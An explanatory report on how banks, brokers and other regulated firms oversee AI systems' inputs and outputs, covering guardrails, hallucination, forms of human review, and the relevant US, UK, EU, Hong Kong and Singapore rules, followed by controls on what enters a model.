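# How regulated firms oversee the inputs and outputs of AI systems

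## What does it mean to oversee an AI system's inputs and outputs?

Banks, brokers, insurers, financial advisers and other regulated firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise documents, draft letters, score applications and, in a few cases, carry out transactions. A firm oversees such a system by controlling what goes into it, checking what comes out, and deciding which results a person must look at before anyone relies on them. The input is everything the model receives for a task: the user's request, the firm's own instructions, and any documents or client data that software attaches. The output is whatever the model returns, which may be text, a score, a recommendation or a request to take an action.

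The firm that uses an AI system, called the deploying firm, often gets the model, or a finished product containing one, from a supplier. It is still accountable to its clients and its regulator for the result.

Much of the difficulty comes from large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of writing to generate text one fragment at a time. Drafting tools, chatbots and meeting assistants mostly run on them. They are a type of generative AI, which covers models that produce text, images or computer code.

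### One task, from request to record

A hypothetical wealth manager advises private clients on their savings and investments. Its advisers use an assistant built on another company's language model. After each client meeting, the assistant summarizes the transcript. Once the adviser decides on a recommendation, the assistant drafts a letter explaining it to the client.

Suppose an adviser and a client have talked about moving some of the client's cash into an investment fund. The adviser types a one-line request for a letter recommending the fund, and software adds most of the input. It first adds the firm's standing instructions, which the adviser may never have read: use plain English, include the risk warning, promise no returns, and state only facts in the client's file. It then searches the firm's records and attaches the meeting transcript, the client's answers to a questionnaire about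 risk, and the fund's fact sheet. Errors can enter the input before the model runs. If the search picks up an old questionnaire instead of the current one, the model may write a competent letter from out-of-date facts.

The software combines all this into one input and sends it to the model, which often runs on the supplier's computers. The model returns a draft, and automatic checks run on it before the adviser sees it. A guardrail is an automatic check that can block, change or flag an input or output. One might block a draft that contains another client's account number, or flag a missing risk warning. A grounding check tests whether the source documents support each statement in the draft. Firms also put guardrails before the model to remove data that the supplier should not receive.

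The adviser then reads the draft, edits it, and accepts or rejects it. If she accepts it, the letter goes to the client. The system stores a record of the task, called a trace, which contains the inputs, the model version, the output, the check results, the adviser's edits and her final decision. With a full trace, someone investigating a complaint a year later can work out whether a wrong figure came from the transcript, the search, the model or the adviser's edits.

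The meeting summary follows the same route. It goes into the client's file, where a later search may retrieve it as a source, so it is riskier than it looks for a document that stays inside the firm. If the summary records that the client can leave her money invested for a decade, when she said she might need it soon, the next letter may repeat the mistake. A grounding check that compares that letter with the summary will not catch it.

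### Why a language model is harder to check than a formula

Financial firms checked models long before language models existed. A lender's credit-scoring formula takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant and returns a number. The same facts always give the same number, and staff can run old applications through the formula and compare the scores with who repaid. Cahill's *AI Model Validation in Regulated Financial Firms*, a March 2026 memorandum from a US law firm, explains that this kind of testing assumes a limited range of inputs, a limited range of outputs, and a true answer that doesn't change, but language models upset all three assumptions.

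AI systems that write text give open-ended answers, so testers have no single correct answer to check them against. Two sound letters to the same client may have hardly a sentence in common, yet adding or removing one "not" can make a sound letter harmful. Cahill describes a substitute that compares meaning instead of wording. Testers check whether the system's outputs in daily use reach materially the same conclusions as its outputs in testing. Regulators have not formally endorsed this method, and it can miss a mistake that the model makes every time, because the outputs will still be consistent.

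The answers vary as well, because language models usually choose each fragment of text partly at random. The same request can produce a correct letter in the morning and a flawed one in the afternoon. A single successful test shows that the system can get a case right but gives little evidence of how often it will, so testers have to run the same case many times. The model itself may also change from one month to the next. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among banks, technology companies and academics, who noted that suppliers often change their products at short notice and that the firms using them may have little control over the changes.

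Hallucination is the tendency of a language model to produce fluent statements that are false. *GenAI*, 2026 guidance from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, defines it as information that is inaccurate or misleading "yet is presented as factual". The lawyers at Cahill define it as information that appears plausible but is inaccurate or has no support in the source material. A model might write that a client pays the higher rate of income tax when her file contains nothing about tax. That statement is unsupported even if it happens to be true. The model might also copy a wrong date of birth from the file, producing a statement that is supported but false. A grounding check can catch the unsupported tax rate but not the wrong date, because the date matches the file.

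Hallucinations are hard to spot because a language model can state an invented figure as confidently as a real one, whereas a junior colleague who is unsure of a figure may leave a gap or add a query in the margin. Some serious errors involve no false statement. For example, a summary may lead to bad advice because it leaves out the client's remark about needing her money soon.

Older formulas, such as credit scores, can be biased and can become less accurate when the economy changes. But their errors repeat, so a tester who finds one can usually reproduce it and measure how many cases it affects. With a language model, a reviewer may find an error, run the task again and get a result without it.

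### Where the person stands

Human review can happen before an output takes effect, while the system is running, or afterwards. The timing determines what the reviewer can still prevent.

Under prior approval, a person must accept an output before it has any effect. The wealth manager's adviser does this with every letter. This gives the adviser a chance to catch each error before it reaches the client, but it takes time to read every letter, even the ones without errors.

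Under live supervision, a person watches a running system and can pause it, take over a conversation or switch it off. A chatbot that replies to clients immediately leaves no time to approve each reply, but Cahill points out that brokers must still supervise what their chatbots tell investors. The person watching typically works from alerts and counts, with a few conversations open on the screen, and has to notice trouble quickly enough to act on it. Members of the Bank of England's consortium discussed whether the fastest systems will leave time for that. Some also asked what else a kill switch might disrupt, for example if stopping a faulty system also blocked payments.

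In after-the-fact sampling, a person reviews a selection of outputs already in use. This is too late to protect the client whose letter was wrong, though the firm can still correct the letter and put things right with her. The firm can use sampling to estimate how often errors get through, including errors the approving advisers missed.

Firms can easily combine these arrangements. At the wealth manager, advisers approve every letter, an operations team watches the system's warnings during the day, and a compliance officer regularly rereads some of the sent letters.

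People in the industry often call prior approval "human in the loop" and live supervision "human on the loop", but they use the first phrase loosely. Cahill introduces it as review by a qualified person before anyone uses an output, but then describes it in practice as ongoing monitoring with periodic checks. FINRA similarly places "human-in-the-loop review" under monitoring and includes regular checks for errors or bias. So a firm that reports having a human in the loop might mean that someone reads every letter, or only a handful now and then. The consortium's members discussed whether the phrase needs a consistent definition. One warned against a separate meaning for each sector, because suppliers sell the same tools to every sector.

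Some question whether a person in any of these positions is enough. One consortium member thought that errors may become difficult to detect as firms use more AI, and that firms may then need to monitor a system's individual components in real time rather than its outputs. Lawyers at Cahill worry more about automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, and warn that a human checkpoint "may become a formality rather than a control". For example, an adviser who has approved many good drafts may read the next one faster.

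### Single letters, launch tests and the whole process

By reading a letter before it goes out, the adviser can judge whether it is fit to send, but she learns very little about the system that drafted it. To assess the system, the firm tests the assistant before launch. Staff run it on past or invented meetings, including awkward ones, and judge whether experienced advisers would accept the drafts. FINRA treats this testing, which covers privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, as separate from the monitoring that follows. In its guidance, monitoring means watching prompts and responses while the tool is in use, and may include keeping logs and recording which model version produced each answer.

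A firm needs both because test results go out of date. They describe one version of the model, with one set of instructions, on the cases that the testers thought of. Later changes in a system's inputs or performance are called drift, and they can happen even when nobody modifies the model. Cahill lists several causes, including new data sources, changes to the software that retrieves documents, and employees who try the tool on work it wasn't designed for. For example, the wealth manager might test an assistant on investment letters, and advisers might later start asking it to explain inheritance tax. The test results would still be correct for the letters, but they wouldn't apply to the tax questions.

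Some faults show up only across many outputs. For example, the assistant might describe the risks of one fund a little more gently than the risks of its rivals. A careful reader would find nothing wrong with any single letter, but would see the pattern by comparing a few months of them. Oversight of the whole process includes that kind of comparison. It also covers the people around the model, including whether advisers have time to read what they approve, whether anyone follows up on warnings, and who may rewrite the standing instructions.

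### How widely firms use these systems

The wealth manager's assistant does work that is now ordinary. FINRA's member brokerage firms use generative AI most often for "Summarization and Information Extraction", which means condensing long texts and pulling out names, relationships and key facts. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), a news article on the regulator's report for 2027.

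Figures from the United Kingdom look much higher. In October, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators caution that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions have changed between surveys.

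The UK survey counts AI of any kind, including the statistical models that banks have used for years, while the FINRA figure counts only generative AI. The results also depend on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a broader survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of financial and real estate firms had adopted AI. Across the economy, larger firms were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to have adopted it. The 86% figure is therefore a poor guide to AI use at a two-person advice firm.

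The shift towards generative AI is clearer than the overall level. Generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that UK firms reported in 2026. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative tools, accounted for 17% of uses. The two categories do not match exactly, but this probably does not explain the whole gap. The share of systems from third-party suppliers has also grown. DIGIT puts it at 39% of all reported systems and 53% of those that firms class as highly material.

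Most of this work happens out of clients' sight. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), four of the five most common uses were back-office functions, with process automation (79%) and data visualisation (75%) at the top. The UK survey also asked about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps using tools, with limited human involvement. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents, though the term evidently covers a lot of ground:

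| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live human involvement | 2% |

Only 16% of these firms use agents for automated messages to customers, but 34% either do so or plan to. No more than 9% expect to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes in the next year.

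Controls are less common than the policies that call for them. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms in the detailed survey have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half carry out ongoing monitoring, and a similar share review their systems periodically.

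## What do the rules require firms to monitor and review?

It is hard to say how many of the UK firms without ongoing monitoring are breaking a rule. Most of the rules that apply to them are older than language models and do not mention AI, and much of what regulators have since published about AI is advice.

Binding law includes statutes and the rulebooks of regulators with legal powers. A firm that breaks it can be fined or lose its licence. Supervisory guidance sets out how a regulator expects firms to meet the law. A firm can usually depart from guidance but should be ready to explain why. Examples of good practice carry the least weight, because they only describe what some firms do well or badly. A firm can work differently as long as it follows the underlying rules.

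The rules also differ in what they require. If a rule requires human review of each output, the wealth manager's advisers must read every letter their AI assistant drafts. If it requires a supervisory system, the firm needs written procedures, someone in charge and checks that are likely to catch problems, but it may choose to read only some of the letters. Other rules require a good outcome and leave the method to the firm. The wealth manager could read every letter and still break such a rule if the letters repeatedly led clients to buy funds that harmed them.

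### Brokers in the United States

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every brokerage firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA rules. FINRA intends its rules to be technology-neutral, so this duty is the same whether a person or a language model writes a letter. Because the standard is reasonable design, neither one bad letter nor a year without complaints is enough to show whether a firm has met it.

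The rule requires firms to have procedures for reviewing letters and emails to clients under a registered principal, a supervisor who has passed FINRA's qualifying exams. A firm can decide how much to review based on risk, and it need not review everything before it goes out. If it reviews only some messages, it must train its staff in the procedures and check that they follow them. The firm must also record who reviewed which message and when. Just opening a message does not count as reviewing it, which matters for firms whose staff approve AI drafts with a click.

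Rule 2210, on communications with the public, sets stricter requirements for material that reaches many people. A written message that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a "retail communication", and a principal must generally approve it before use. A message to 25 or fewer is "correspondence", which falls under the risk-based review in Rule 3110. Both must be fair and balanced and may not contain false, misleading or promissory statements.

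A US broker with an assistant like the wealth manager's could therefore face different duties for the same text, depending on how many clients receive it. If the assistant drafts a letter to one client, the firm may send it without a principal's approval and include it in a sample for later review. If the firm sends that letter to 26 retail clients in the same month, a principal must normally approve it first. The same threshold applies whether or not the firm uses AI.

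Chatbots are hard to classify because every client sees a different answer. In a May 2024 FAQ on its advertising rules, FINRA explained that the category depends on the nature of a chatbot's messages and how many people receive them. It also confirmed that firms are responsible for what AI writes on their behalf. In June 2024, FINRA issued Regulatory Notice 24-09, which created no new duties but reminded firms that existing rules apply to generative AI, including tools bought from suppliers.

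FINRA's 2026 oversight report goes into more detail about monitoring but has less legal force. It lists measures, such as logging prompts and reviewing outputs, that firms "may want to consider". FINRA has no rule specific to AI, so a broker that doesn't track model versions hasn't broken one, though record-keeping rules may still require it to store some of this material. But if a misleading letter reached clients, an examiner could ask whether a supervisory system without such monitoring was reasonably designed.

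Some brokers also use AI for supervision, for example to pick out suspicious employee emails. In its 2024 notice, FINRA told these firms that their procedures should address the model's reliability and accuracy. In its 2026 report, FINRA softened "should address" to "may consider", but Rule 3110 still applies to the people and software that carry out the review.

### Banks in the United States

For fifteen years, US banks followed detailed Federal Reserve guidance on models. It was known as SR 11-7, after the number of the letter that announced it in 2011. The Federal Reserve asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers challenge its logic, to monitor its performance, and to compare its predictions with what happened. Banks applied the guidance to credit scores, loss forecasts and many other calculations.

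On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists it among the documents they rescinded. The new guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators.

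The new guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, this still includes AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. The guidance therefore covers a large bank's credit-scoring model, but not the language model that summarises the applicant's file for the loan officer, even if the officer relies more on the summary than on the score.

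The guidance states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply, even for the models it covers. The OCC expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance describes validation and monitoring as sound principles and does not require a person to review individual outputs.

A bank that uses a language model must still obey lending law and operate safely, but the exclusion leaves it without official guidance on how to test the model. The regulators plan to ask banks and others for information about their use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, still described that request as planned. Until the regulators go further, a bank could reasonably apply the old guidance's practices to its language models, but doing so would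 be voluntary.

### Outcomes and named managers in the United Kingdom

Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the FCA does not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules" (BCLP, *AI regulation in financial services*, 2025). Instead, the FCA relies mainly on two existing sets of rules, one about what happens to customers and one about who is responsible inside the firm.

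The Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. Firms must also monitor the outcomes customers get, including whether some groups do worse than others, and a firm's board must review the results at least once a year. The duty does not specify how many outputs a person must read.

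If the wealth manager's assistant played down one fund's risks in every letter, the Consumer Duty would require the firm to look across its clients for signs of the problem, such as clients in that fund who did not understand what they could lose. Approving each letter before it was sent would not satisfy that duty by itself.

Under the senior managers regime, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they run. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the FCA can take action against the manager personally, provided it can show that the manager didn't take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. An executive responsible for advice doesn't have to read the assistant's letters, but if the assistant caused widespread harm, the executive would want to show that someone had tested it, that reports on its errors reached management, and that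 management acted on them.

The FCA's more general principles also require firms to control their affairs responsibly. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) argues that a firm could breach them by failing to monitor its AI tools' outputs or to understand how the tools reach decisions. This is a law firm's prediction about enforcement, but it follows from the text of the principles, which cover a firm's systems whatever technology they use. Bird & Bird's *The FCA publishes its expectations of UK financial services firms* adds that firms must handle complaints about AI decisions as fairly as any others, and that customers keep their usual routes to compensation.

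UK banks also answer to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises their financial soundness. Its model risk principles, in effect since 2024, define a model broadly enough to include systems with qualitative outputs, so a language model can fall within them even though the US guidance excludes it. The principles apply to the larger banks that use their own models to calculate capital, and say these banks should validate and monitor models in proportion to risk.

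Firms told the FCA that they struggled to apply general rules to new uses of AI, and early in 2026 the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from its supervision, its discussions with industry, and its AI Lab. The lab's programmes include live testing of AI systems with the regulator involved, according to Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK*. Some of the examples should therefore reflect how systems behaved in practice as well as what firms wrote in their policies.

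The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), divides the FCA's examples of good and poor practice into the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with these examples and to be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. The examples also cover suppliers, and O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports the FCA's concern that firms may depend on them too heavily. This concern suggests that firms should check outputs in their own business rather than rely only on a supplier's assurances.

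Commentators disagree about how much the examples settle. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone thinks they show where controls matter most. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, he points to AI that informs decisions with "significant financial consequences for customers". David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the findings shed little light on what the FCA expects, and he sees a gap in senior managers' accountability, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). His complaint has some force, because managers must take reasonable steps, and examples from other firms can suggest what those steps are but can't confirm that they would be enough.

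Firms have reason to take the examples seriously anyway. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act on AI failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. The FCA would have to base any penalty on the existing rules, but it could cite the examples as evidence that a firm had fair warning. The FCA is also acting on the recommendations of the Mills Review, an inquiry into AI in retail financial services, and the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out separate expectations for firms that use agents.

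### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI directly. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include those for two financial uses. One is assessing a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score, except to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The high-risk list omits investment advice, motor and home insurance, and the handling of insurance claims.

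Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The article specifically requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

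Article 26 requires the deploying firm to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The firm must monitor the system in operation, and if it sees a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider. To the extent that the firm controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

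Neither article requires a person to approve each credit score. The overseer must be able to reject any particular output, but the depth of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for lending.

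These duties do not yet apply to lenders and insurers. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems used on their own, including those that decide access to essential services such as credit, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products.

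The high-risk rules also generally exempt systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that introduces a scoring system in 2027 might therefore avoid the duties for some time after December, but it would lose that protection if it significantly redesigned the system.

The wealth manager's assistant would probably not be high-risk if the firm operated in the EU, because it only summarises meetings and drafts investment letters. Investment firms must still meet the EU's existing rules on suitability and fair communication. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the national regulators, confirmed in 2024 that those rules apply when firms use AI. If the firm began offering loans and used a model to score applicants, that model would be on the high-risk list.

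### When is human involvement meaningful?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if that decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 has applied since 2018, so it already covers automated lending, well before the AI Act will.

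A firm can still fully automate such decisions, but only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view, and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore doesn't require human review of every output. A firm can involve a person in the decision from the start or, in the permitted cases, automate it and provide a person on request.

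Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities confirmed in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if human oversight is only a "token gesture". The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. A lender therefore cannot describe its refusals as human decisions if a clerk only presses a button to confirm each one.

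The EU's Court of Justice considered another way firms might avoid the rules in the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving an unfavourable score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency gave only general information and treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided whom to refuse.

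The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. The judges also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's final step counted as the decision. The applicant would have to seek an explanation from a lender that might not know how the score worked, while the agency that did know would not have to give one under these provisions.

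The judgment matters to any firm that buys scores or recommendations from a supplier. A person who takes the final step but nearly always follows the machine may not count as having made the decision. The ruling concerned a numerical score that settled most applications, and the judges did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as relying on it strongly. Whether the ruling also covers fraud alerts or rankings of insurance claims depends on how firms use them.

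Human involvement in the same lending decision can be meaningful or nominal. Suppose one officer sees an applicant's name and a red or green light, and has a few seconds per case to meet targets. The officer presses "confirm" several hundred times a day and cannot approve an applicant with a red light. A second officer sees the score together with the applicant's income, debts and explanation for a missed payment. She can approve a low scorer, is trained to recognise when the score is unreliable, and sometimes overrules it. Only the second officer's involvement is likely to be meaningful, although a simple process chart would show a human in the loop in both cases.

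A firm can check its traces for evidence that reviewers have real power, such as how long they spent on each case, which documents they opened, and how often they changed the result. None of these measures is conclusive. If a reviewer never overrules a model, the reviewer may lack real power or the model may be unusually good. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has advised firms that reviewers should weigh a system's recommendation and consider other factors, rather than apply it routinely.

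The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have been in force since February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated analysis of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations specifying when human involvement is or is not meaningful.

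The reform also lets UK firms make significant automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, without needing one of the three older exceptions. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The firm must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A UK lender could therefore refuse applicants automatically, as long as those safeguards work. If it also serves customers in the EU, it must follow the stricter EU rules for them.

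These rules matter less for the wealth manager than for a lender, because the wealth manager's advisers choose the recommendation before the assistant drafts a letter, and they can rewrite the draft. But if the firm let a model choose each client's fund and gave advisers a minute to approve each choice, the quality of their involvement could become a legal question, at least where the choice seriously affected the client.

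### Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which licenses brokers, advisers and fund managers, comes closest to requiring human review of each AI output in client advice. Its circular of 12 November 2024, which took effect immediately, covers firms that use generative language models in their regulated business, including models inside products they buy. The circular sets out principles on senior management's responsibility, model risk, cybersecurity and data, and suppliers, which firms can apply in proportion to risk.

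The SFC treats using a language model to provide clients with investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. For these uses, it expects firms to have a human in the loop check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. It also expects firms to test whether small changes in a prompt alter the answer, validate and monitor the model, and warn clients that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be wrong.

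If the wealth manager worked in Hong Kong, having advisers read every letter would fit this expectation. A firm would have difficulty meeting it with a chatbot that gave investment advice immediately, because nobody could check an answer before the client saw it. The expectation concerns facts, but a letter can describe a fund correctly and still recommend it to the wrong client, so the reviewer also has to consider Hong Kong's separate suitability rules. The circular's force comes from the SFC's power to decide who is fit to hold a licence, since it is not itself legislation.

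Singapore's approach covers more firms and more kinds of AI, but it is less specific about individual outputs. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. MAS would expect firms to identify where they use AI, judge how much each use matters, and set controls in proportion to the risk. TechNode Global lists human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management among those controls. Hogan Lovells describes the guidelines as supervisory expectations and includes hallucination among the risks that prompted them.

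MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and the controls over an AI system's life cycle follow a year later. MAS guidelines carry no penalties of their own, but MAS can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm's risk.

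Singapore also has a large body of good practice. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes a toolkit that MAS developed with a group of firms, and a handbook on generative AI guardrails from the country's banking association. The handbook uses "guardrails" to mean guidelines and processes as well as automatic checks, so a bank in Singapore that reports having guardrails may be referring partly to staff procedures.

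### The rules compared

Few of these texts require a person to review an output before it is used. Where they do, the requirement depends on audience size in the United States and on the type of service in Hong Kong.

| Rule or text | Legal force | Human review of each output? | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding | No, firms can review by risk | A reasonable supervisory system |
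| US: FINRA Rule 2210 | Binding | Usually, for messages to more than 25 retail investors in 30 days | Prior approval and fair content |
| US: Notice 24-09 and 2026 report (FINRA) | Guidance | No, review is a suggestion | Existing rules apply to AI |
| US: 2026 bank model guidance (OCC) | Guidance, not enforceable | No | Sound model management; excludes generative AI |
| UK: Consumer Duty | Binding | No | Good outcomes, with monitoring |
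| UK: senior managers regime | Binding | No | Reasonable steps by named individuals |
| UK: October 2026 examples (FCA) | Good practice | Not by themselves | Help in applying existing rules |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding; listed financial uses from 2 December 2027 | No | Effective oversight by competent people |
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | No, but limits solely automated significant decisions | Human intervention and a right to contest, in permitted cases |
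| UK: 2025 data reform | Binding | No | Safeguards if human involvement is not meaningful |
| Hong Kong: SFC circular | Guidance | Yes, for advice, recommendations and research | Factual check before the client sees the output |
| Singapore: MAS guidelines (Digital Policy Alert) | Guidance, in stages from October 2027 | No general requirement | Risk management and controls in proportion to risk |

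## How do firms control what goes into the model?

Most of these rules let a firm choose its own checks, and some of the most useful ones run before the model does. They can keep passport numbers from reaching a supplier that might lose them, or block an old questionnaire from being attached so that the model can't draft from it. At the wealth manager, an adviser's request goes through several such checks, starting with one on the tool she is using.

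### Approved tools, and the ones staff use anyway

FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) suggests that brokers set up a formal process, involving both business and technology experts, for approving uses of generative AI. The *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (2026) from the JFSC, Jersey's financial regulator, recommends a register of important AI systems that records what each is for, what data goes in and who oversees it. It also advises firms to keep sensitive data out of unapproved third-party tools. Mondaq's *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI and Cyber Risk Management and Governance* notes FINRA's suggestion that contracts for third-party tools forbid putting sensitive data into open-source AI tools.

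Firms look for unapproved AI use mainly in their network records. Software compares the web addresses that staff visit with a list of known AI services, and either blocks the visit or logs it. Data loss prevention software scans text that staff paste into web pages for things like account numbers. These methods miss services too new for the list, AI features inside ordinary office software, and anything staff type into their own phones.

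Unapproved use of AI tools is probably common. In August 2025 the news site Cybernews surveyed about 1,000 US employees and found that 59% used AI tools their employer had not approved, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. Among executives and senior managers the figure was 93%. MarketingProfs reports that three-quarters of the people using unapproved tools thought they might have shared sensitive information with them, and that 57% said their direct manager knew and was supportive. Nearly a quarter of employers had no official AI policy, according to RegTech Analyst's *59% of employees use unapproved AI tools at work*, so some of these employees had no approved list to consult.

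A later survey helps explain why people do this. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that in May 2026, 76% of 1,020 employees used AI tools they had found themselves, and 52% worked for an employer that supplied either no AI tools or only free public ones. Neither survey was limited to finance.

The available figures for UK finance come from Smarsh, which sells monitoring of business communications. HRreview's *UK financial services employees call for AI transparency and safeguards* reports that 37% of staff often used public AI tools. But Smarsh counted Microsoft 365 Copilot as a public tool, and many employers buy it for their staff, so the figure doesn't measure unapproved use. *UK finance staff use generative AI daily, survey finds* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 61% of the 2,000 people in a larger Smarsh survey used generative AI every day.

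In *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the law firm Debevoise advises brokers to reduce unsupervised use by providing approved tools and training. That seems more promising than a ban alone, because an adviser with many letters to write and no approved tool has an obvious reason to use an unapproved one on her phone.

### User permissions

When the adviser signs in to the approved assistant, the software checks what her role allows. These access rules are fixed. For example, advisers may draft letters for their own clients, while trainees may only summarise meetings. The JFSC recommends strong authentication, such as a password plus a code, particularly where an AI system can reach sensitive data or take actions that affect customers.

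Access rules produce the same result for the same request, which makes them easy to test. They fail when the records they rely on are wrong. If an adviser moves to another team and nobody updates her role, the assistant will still open her old clients' files. Rules based on roles also can't detect an authorised user with an improper reason for access, such as an adviser who looks up a client because he is her neighbour.

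### Detecting and masking personal data

Software can next search the request for personal or confidential data and replace each item with a label such as "[account number]". Firms do this most often when the model runs on a supplier's computers.

The older method is pattern matching. A rule describes the format of an identifier, such as sixteen digits in groups of four, and may require a word like "card" nearby. This works well for email addresses, which look much the same everywhere, but it can mistake a sixteen-digit order number for a card number. It also misses descriptions that can identify a person but follow no pattern, such as "the headmistress of our village school". A trained detector is a model that has learned from labelled examples to use the surrounding words. It can recognise a passport number in an unfamiliar format because the sentence mentions a passport, but its mistakes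 are harder to predict.

Confidential business information is even harder to detect, because information about an unannounced takeover, for example, has no standard format. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on systems that retrieve documents, cites a confidentiality filter that caught only 74% of cases when users left out the project's name.

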